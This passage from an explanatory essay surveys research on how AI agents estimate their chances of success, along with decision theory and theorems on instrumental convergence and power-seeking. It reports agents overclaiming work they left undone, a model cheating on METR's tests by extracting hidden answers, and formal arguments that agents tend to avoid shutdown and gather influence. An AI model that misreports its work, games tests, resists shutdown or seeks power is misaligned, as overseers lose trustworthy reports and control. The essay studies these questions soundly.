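| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 (0.62) | 39 (0.58) | 26 (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 (0.53) | 55 (0.51) | 40 (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 (0.64) | 34 (0.55) | 20 (0.64) |

In all three models, estimates made before the attempt distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary estimates made after it, even though the estimator had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the estimate beforehand was 45% because the task depended on an exact name that the model might not know. It rose to 82% after the estimator saw a tidy patch, but the patch failed. The uncertainty is large, though. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from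 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Even if there were no real difference, three independent comparisons would all point the same way a quarter of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through an attempt to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. The estimate fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded than in those that failed, so a falling estimate did not signal failure. Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite trend in the Sonnet models, whose confidence rose. In their experiment each agent judged its own work, while here a copy judged the record of another agent's work, and the tasks were harder. It isn't clear which of these differences matters.

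Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have done as well. For the other two, it lowered the estimates for bad patches more, though the difference could be due to chance. Asking several models for predictions before the attempt would not have helped much. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

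Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models are overconfident because they favour their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex did rate its own patches higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own, and the estimates were too high in every combination. The optimizer's curse could also contribute to the overconfidence if a model compares several plans before choosing one, but the researchers didn't test that in this experiment.

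### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced most of those in the two studies. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) collected the same kind of advance estimate from GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights, and from two small models. On 100 tasks that required typing commands into a terminal, GLM-5.2 predicted an average success rate of about 86% and achieved 73%. Tmax-9B predicted 77% and achieved 55%, and Qwen3.5-9B predicted 80% and achieved 42%. On a harder set of tasks, all three models' predictions fell, but by less than their success rates. For one of those tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none of its 32.

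A model that fails less often has less room to overestimate its success rate, so a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. GLM-5.2 solved 73% of its tasks, so it could overestimate by at most 27 points, and it did so by 13. Tmax-9B overestimated by 22 points out of a possible 45. Both errors are just under half of the maximum, so GLM-5.2 may have come closer to the truth mainly because it failed less often. As models improve, their overconfidence on any fixed set of tasks has to shrink, even if they get no better at recognising the tasks they will fail.

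### Training an agent to predict failure

Prompting alone has left most of this overconfidence in place, and elaborate prompts may make agents less successful at their tasks. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the average success rate across five models and five benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the prompts required more detailed uncertainty estimates.

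Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained agents by reinforcement learning. The main agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and played a text game with household tasks. At every step it stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. Part of its reward was

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². This is highest when c = p, so the agent does best by stating its true chance.

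Before training, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.740 over all steps. Hathidara compared this with a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken and rates later steps as less likely to belong to a success. The baseline had a higher AUROC of 0.817.

Counting steps works this well because failed attempts tend to last longer. Suppose every success takes 10 steps and every failure takes 50. A random step from a success then comes earlier in its attempt than a random step from a failure 90% of the time, counting ties as half. So an agent whose confidence simply fell with each step could have a high AUROC without recognising anything about its chances of success. Counting steps also can't help an agent decide whether to accept a task, since the count is the same at the start of every attempt.

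Hathidara therefore looked separately at the first three steps, where the baseline's AUROC is 0.50. In those steps, training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. Over all steps, counting steps still distinguished successes from failures better than the trained agents' confidence did.

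Calibration improved far more, but much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. It solved only about 20% of its tasks both before and after training, while its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

When Hathidara compared only successful and failed attempts at the same task, training made no clear difference to how well the household agent told them apart. An agent needs this ability to decide whether to abandon an attempt and start again, while choosing which tasks to accept mainly requires comparing tasks. In a second text game, the trained agent got better at this in the first few steps, but Hathidara couldn't tell whether the reward for good estimates was the cause. Each version of the reward had only one training run, and few tasks had both successes and failures to compare.

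### Information the agent does not act on

A model can contain information about its chances of success that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from the internal activity of three fairly small Qwen and DeepSeek models. These predictions were better than those based on features of the models' output.

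Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar for actions in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, where it had to pick up a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal. The model received the whole grid at every step. The researchers trained *probes*, simple programs that read facts from a model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open.

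The model still made poor moves. In each of three cases the researchers examined, it walked into a wall, even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately. Training a model to predict its environment, as the Qwen-AgentWorld team did, would have done little to prevent these mistakes, because the model could already tell where the wall was.

In a related test, a probe (a program trained on the model's internal activity) predicted the best move 96.0% of the time but the model's actual move only 45.4% of the time. This suggests that the model's activity reflects the right choice more clearly than its behaviour does. But the model's moves would have been harder to predict in any case, because the model picked them partly at random, while the best moves follow a strict rule. Okcu and colleagues also caution that a probe can find information the model never uses. And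 when they ask the model a separate question, it may work out something it hadn't when it chose its move.

An agent that doesn't always act on what it knows may, like Professor Procrastinate, fail to follow a policy that would succeed. It can therefore overestimate its chances of success even if its model of the task is correct.

### Measuring success from outside

An agent could use a record of its past results to correct its estimates, but someone else may have to keep that record. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Tara Research (2026) asked coding agents based on 12 models to review sets of files. The agents left some files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. If these agents had estimated their success rate from their own reports, they would have badly overestimated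 it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on its own set of over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. From the results, METR calculates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. ("Horizon" here doesn't refer to the number of steps an agent may take.) A model with a ten-hour horizon can't be relied on for ten-hour tasks, since it fails half of them.

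In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Its estimate depended heavily on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
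| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting those attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. But any cheating that METR failed to detect would make even the lowest figure too high.

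The three figures differ so much partly because they measure success at different goals. Reading the hidden answer achieves the goal of passing the tests by any means, but not the goal of solving the problem within the rules, at which the model's best chance may be much lower. It can also be unclear which goal an agent's own estimate refers to. If an agent plans to cheat, its estimate of a 90% chance of passing the tests could be exactly right, yet its user could learn almost nothing from it about whether the software will work.

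## Choosing a goal, testing first, or extending one's influence

An agent that has estimated its chances of fulfilling a goal can pursue it, settle for another, find out more first, or try to extend its influence. The estimate alone doesn't determine which of these is best.

### When a low chance is worth taking

Suppose a project costs 30 whether or not it succeeds, and pays 100 if it does. If it succeeds with probability p, it is worth 100p − 30 on average, so an agent with no better option should attempt it if p is above 0.3. If the project paid 1,000 instead, even a 5% chance of success would justify the cost, although the attempt would probably fail.

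Failure can also cost more than the money already spent. If the payoff is V, the cost is C and failure brings a further loss of F, the attempt is worthwhile when

p > (C + F) / (V + F).

For the original project, a further loss of 50 raises the required chance of success from 30% to 53%, and a further loss of 10,000 raises it to 99.3%. These thresholds apply to an agent that cares only about average outcomes. Someone who would go bankrupt after one failure should require a higher chance of success.

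An agent often needs to know only whether its chance of success is above or below the threshold. If a search has found a plan with a 40% chance of success and a relaxed version of the problem gives an upper bound of 80%, the agent can start on the original project without narrowing that range. Attempting a goal is different from promising to achieve it, so an agent may sensibly take a 5% chance as long as it tells anyone relying on the result that it will probably fail.

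### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people rarely know enough to work out their best option. Instead they *satisfice*, meaning they set an *aspiration level* and take the first option that meets it. The level rises if good options prove easy to find and falls if they prove hard to find.

One of Simon's examples was someone selling a house. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between €200,000 and €300,000, and waiting for each one costs the seller €2,000.

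| Lowest offer she accepts | Average number of offers | Average price minus waiting costs |
|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | 1 | €248,000 |
| €250,000 | 2 | €271,000 |
| €280,000 | 5 | €280,000 |
| €298,000 | 50 | €199,000 |

The best level is €280,000, but the seller can calculate this only if she knows the range of offers. If she holds out for €350,000, she never sells. If she starts there and lowers her demand by €10,000 after each refusal, she gets about €262,000 on average. This is less than she would get with the best rule but more than she would get by taking the first offer, and she doesn't need to know the market.

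After a run of bad luck, though, lowered aspirations can perpetuate themselves, just as low estimates can.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used this fable as his model of *adaptive preferences*. He criticized the idea of judging a society by how far people get what they want. If people stop wanting whatever they can't have, a society could score well by offering them very little. An artificial agent could inflate its success rate in a similar way. When the footpath closes, a robot could change its goal from fetching six apples to staying at home, and its success rate would rise to 100% even though its achievable range had shrunk.

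Elster objected to only some of the changes in preference that follow a change in what is possible. Someone who moves to the country because she can't afford the city may learn from experience that she likes the country better. If so, she will stay even when she can afford to move back, whereas a sour-grapes preference tends to reverse once the missing option becomes available. He also made an exception for people who deliberately shape their own desires, as the Stoics recommended, because they typically learn to value what they have instead of disparaging what they lack, as the fox does.

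Donald Bruckner went further in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), arguing that an adapted preference can be rational if the person endorses it on reflection. But reflection may not be enough of a safeguard. The economist Amartya Sen had pointed out that people living in lasting deprivation often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and they might sincerely endorse wanting no more.

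An agent can avoid much of the problem by changing what it pursues without changing what it values. The fox can walk away and still believe the grapes are sweet, which gives it a reason to come back with a ladder. An agent that works for someone else should be even more careful. The robot can tell the household that its best chance of getting six apples is now 2/3 and let the household decide whether three would be enough.

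### Paying to find out

Now suppose the agent doesn't know its chance of success in the project that costs 30 and pays 100. The chance is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.1, so it averages 0.35, and committing now is worth 35 − 30 = 5.

For a price of 3, the agent can learn the chance before it decides. If the chance is 0.6, it goes ahead and expects to gain 60 − 30 = 30. If the chance is 0.1, going ahead would lose 20 on average, so the agent declines and gets nothing. Testing first is therefore worth

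1/2 × 30 + 1/2 × 0 − 3 = 12.

The test helps only when it stops the agent. A free test would be worth 15, so the agent should pay up to 10 for it.

Most tests make mistakes. If this one gives the right answer with probability r, an agent that follows it expects

1/2 × r × 30 − 1/2 × (1 − r) × 20 = 25r − 10

before paying for it. At r = 0.9 this comes to 12.5, but at r = 0.6 it is only 5, which is what the agent can get by committing without a test. At a price of 3, the test has to be right more than 72% of the time to be worth buying.

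The agent could also try the project on a small scale first. Suppose a trial succeeds with the same probability as the real project, and the agent goes ahead only if the trial succeeds. This plan has an expected value of 1/2 × 0.6 × 30 − 1/2 × 0.1 × 20 = 8, so the agent should give up at most 3 for one trial. With two trials, the best rule is to go ahead unless both fail, which has an expected value of 10.7.

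It seems that free information can never hurt an agent. As Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, an agent that learns something can still ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, so learning never shrinks its achievable range. The statistician I. J. Good proved a corresponding theorem about expected value.

The argument can fail if someone else has predicted how the agent will use the information. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent that wants only paperclips. A perfectly reliable predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand one back, and nothing otherwise. The agent will learn the prediction before it decides unless it gives up 90 paperclips now. Once it knows, it has no reason to hand one back, so the predictor will have given it nothing. If it gives up the 90 to stay ignorant,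 and treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction, it will hand one back and finish with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. A planner that foresees its own later choices therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid free information. One that can bind itself to a plan does better, because it hands a paperclip back whatever it learns and finishes with 99.

### Enlarging the range

Instead of testing, the agent could improve its chances. Suppose equipment costing 8 would raise the project's two possible chances of success, from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.1 to 0.3. The average chance becomes 0.55, and buying the equipment is worth 55 − 30 − 8 = 17, which is more than testing is worth. The agent then has no use for the test, because the project at least breaks even at either chance.

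Money, tools and time help with so many goals that some researchers expect capable agents to seek them whatever their final goals are. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom popularized this idea, called *instrumental convergence*. Turner and colleagues introduced POWER, a measure of average attainable utility, and proved a version of instrumental convergence for Markov decision processes.

Their proof counts the goals for which each option is best. Suppose a robot must enter a kitchen, a study or a cupboard, and can never leave the place it enters. If it enters the cupboard, someone switches it off. Its goal gives 10 points per step for one place, 5 for another and 0 for the last, so there are six possible goals. Being switched off is best for two of them, and staying on is best for the other four.

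The general theorem compares two actions, a and b, in the same state. It uses the lists of discounted visits that describe each possible future, and it requires that:

- some swapping of states in pairs turns every future open after b into a future open after a;
- the agent can reach the states that follow a or b only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one, straight away.

Then, for every discount factor and every probability distribution over goals, reassigning the points among the states makes a more likely to be optimal than b at least as often as it makes b more likely than a. If the agent can't return after b, a also leads to at least as much POWER as b for most reassignments.

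Another result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, for which only the long run matters. For most reassignments, such an agent does not end up in any particular resting state when others are available. Being switched off is a resting state with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it. The result does not rule out temporary pauses, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a room on its way elsewhere.

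The theorem requires the symmetry to be exact. If a faulty floor drops the robot into the cellar one time in a hundred when it heads for the kitchen or the study, neither room offers a future as certain as the cupboard does. The first condition then fails and the theorem doesn't apply, even though the robot's choices would hardly change. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the condition hard to satisfy.

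An action that leads to more POWER also isn't always the better choice. Turner gives an environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the second is optimal for most goals, with probability 2/3 compared with 1/3 for the first.

### Agents that don't maximise

Satisficing does not necessarily remove an agent's tendency to keep options open, as Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their result covers any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, including one that tries to minimise utility. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, reassignments of utilities among outcomes that make the agent favour the larger set are at least n times as common as those that make it favour the smaller.

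A satisficer in the model chooses at random among all outcomes that score above a threshold. The table shows how the robot behaves under the six assignments of 10, 5 and 0 points.

| Agent | Staying on more likely | Equally likely | Being off more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Accepts 3 points or more | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Accepts anything | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example has the same numbers. They state that two-thirds of the assignments strictly favour survival for every type of agent in their table, but by their figures only a third do for the satisficer, and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds for the satisficer because no assignment favours death.

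The last row shows why the satisficer tends to stay on. An agent that accepts anything has no reason to stay on, but it does so two times in three because two of its three options involve it. The theorem would not cover an agent that chose among acceptable plans by some other rule, such as using as few resources as possible, because its choice would not depend on expected utilities alone.

### What the theorem leaves open

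Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him with many goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because trying would take too much of his time and probably fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to gather resources.

He then asks how an agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random, with no bias towards any outcome. In a one-off choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is slightly more likely to prefer actions that leave less to chance. If desires follow a bell curve, the spread in an action's expected utility is proportional to √Σp², where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. This is 1 for a certain outcome and 0.71 for a fair coin toss. If the agent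 can choose between two certain outcomes and a coin toss, all leading to different results, the toss is the best option 30% of the time and each certain outcome 35%, because averaging over two results makes extreme values rarer.

In decisions with several stages, Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's own desires and towards actions that allow more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and staying alive may even leave more to chance than dying does.

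Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues partly about what counts as an outcome. In their model, a goal assigns value to states regardless of how the agent reached them. Gallow allows the agent to care about the route as well. For example, an agent that loves calculating digits of π may dislike any interruption, even one that would let it calculate faster later.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem does not support the fear that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that an agent wants control so much that it would be willing to disempower humanity to get it. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown and doesn't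 show this. It matters mainly for a later step in the argument, which is whether people could stop an agent that already wanted such control. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they grant that they have no formal account of when seeking POWER takes it from others.

Thorstad also proposes reversing the theorem's prediction by replacing the single switched-off state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so designers could make agents safe simply by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what the agent would do in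 the original case either. The floor tiles that raised a room's POWER from 0.5 to 0.91 showed the same weakness.

His remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, regardless of what it would do with other goals. Suppose he can help an old lady across the road or rob her. Swapping the values he places on these outcomes would make him a robber, but his upbringing made that swap very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more bad swaps without making him any more dangerous. Similarly, training might make some swaps in an AI agent's goals far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

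This objection seems right about what the theorem proves, but it doesn't settle what training produces. Thorstad's evidence that training instils good values includes a conversation in which the language model GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But what a model says in conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave. The model that Okcu and colleagues tested, for example, walked into walls that it correctly identified when asked.

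### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney tries to keep what is right about instrumental convergence while assuming less about goals and environments. He was responding to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In his framework, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Its achievable range at each point is the set of available *lotteries*, the probability distributions over final outcomes that its strategies would produce. A larger range means more power.

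Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random. He assumes that swapping two outcomes makes no difference to the probabilities, that no region of possible utilities has probability zero, and that the agent almost never values all outcomes equally. The agent maximises expected utility and chooses at random between options that tie. A way of ranking positions is then:

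- *weakly convergent* if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower;
- *strictly convergent* if it is more likely to choose the higher;
- *absolutely convergent* if it chooses the higher with probability 1.

Each of these has to hold for every distribution that meets the assumptions. Tarsney compares four ways one range can be larger than another.

| The larger range | Strongest result |
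|---|---|
| Contains the smaller one and more | Strict |
| Contains the smaller one entirely in its interior | Absolute |
| Contains the smaller one and more after a relabelling of outcomes | Weak |
| Contains the smaller one entirely in its interior after a relabelling | Strict |

The footpath is an example of plain containment, since closing it only removes distributions from the shopping robot's range. If the robot's favourite outcome is three or six apples, it strictly prefers the path open. If its favourite is no apples, it can stay at home either way and is indifferent. A robot that never values two outcomes equally therefore chooses the open path with probability 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6.

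For the second row of the table, suppose an agent gets the outcome it aims for 80% of the time and each of two others 10% of the time. A better tool would raise the first figure to 90% and lower the other two to 5% each. With the tool, the agent can do slightly better than anything it could do without it, by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another will therefore take the tool if it loses nothing by doing so, and will accept at least a small loss or risk to get it.

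Relabelling allows comparisons between positions that offer different outcomes, but the results are weaker. Suppose one path gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while a second path offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) over the same outcomes. Swapping X and Y turns the first path's lottery into one of the two that the second path offers, so the second path has more power in the sense of the third row. But the two paths are equally likely to be chosen, because anyone who prefers X to Y takes the first and anyone who prefers Y to X takes the second.

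Survival fits the first row if an agent that stays alive can produce the same outcomes as if it had died, by choosing to do nothing. This assumes that the agent doesn't care how an outcome came about. If it does care, as Gallow allows, being dead and being alive but idle are different outcomes. Then neither range of outcomes contains the other, and only the rows with relabelling can apply.

### Positions that power cannot rank

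Tarsney also proves that no ranking of this kind can cover every pair of positions. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares two positions:

- in the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each;
- in the second, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three then have 1/6 each.

If the agent hates one outcome and likes the rest equally, the first position is better because it lets the agent rule out the bad outcome, while the second leaves a 1/6 chance of it. If the agent likes one outcome and finds the rest worthless, the second position is better because it gives a 1/2 chance of success, compared with 1/3 in the first.

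Tarsney's assumptions allow a distribution in which nearly all agents are easily pleased, and another in which nearly all are hard to please. Any ranking of the two positions, including a tie, would then be wrong under at least one of these distributions about which position agents are more likely to choose.

Numerical measures have the same problem. Tarsney considers taking the highest probability the agent could give to each set of outcomes and averaging over all sets. Four outcomes form sixteen sets, and both positions score 0.65. If the agent's utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, its average attainable utility is also 0.6 in both positions. Yet an agent of either kind above clearly prefers one position to the other. POWER can rank any two states only because someone has already chosen a distribution of goals.

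The problem shrinks as an agent approaches *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no other position has a higher expected utility, and being close to absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that predictions of power-seeking are more reliable for agents with a good chance of reaching such a position. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what an agent will do.

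Under Tarsney's definition, an agent can have power without taking it from anyone. If friends order a pizza together and each would happily accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises once they want different toppings and stop deferring to one another. Tarsney also sets aside agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

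### When a modest goal is enough

If the footpath is open, a robot that wants three apples can get them with certainty. More influence can't raise the robot's chance of success, and acquiring it would take time. In such a case, a modest goal removes the reason to gain influence, even for an agent that maximises its chance of success.

This changes when success is uncertain. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a reason to take the better tool even if it wants only three apples. If it wants the highest possible chance of getting them, it can always benefit from another backup plan. The reason gets weaker as the chance improves. If success is worth 100 and the agent already has a 99% chance, extra influence can add at most 1 to the expected value.

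The agent's current chance of success also affects how much risk it will take. Suppose it could gamble on gaining absolute power, but would certainly fail at its goal if it lost. An agent with a 30% chance of success without the gamble would accept up to a 70% risk of losing, while one with a 95% chance would accept at most 5%.

Requiring only a set level of reliability can remove the agent's reason to extend its influence. If the household asks for at least a 75% chance of getting three apples, the agent that succeeds 80% of the time needs no better tool. But it also has no reason to refuse one, and if it picks at random among acceptable plans, it may pick one that gains far more influence than the errand requires. The household would have to limit this separately, for example by telling the agent to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources.

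A goal is also harder to fulfil the longer it lasts. Keeping three apples in the house for a day is easy, but over a century even small yearly risks add up, as they do over the steps of a long plan. An agent with the century-long goal and a 75% requirement would need more money, better storage or more control over who enters the kitchen.
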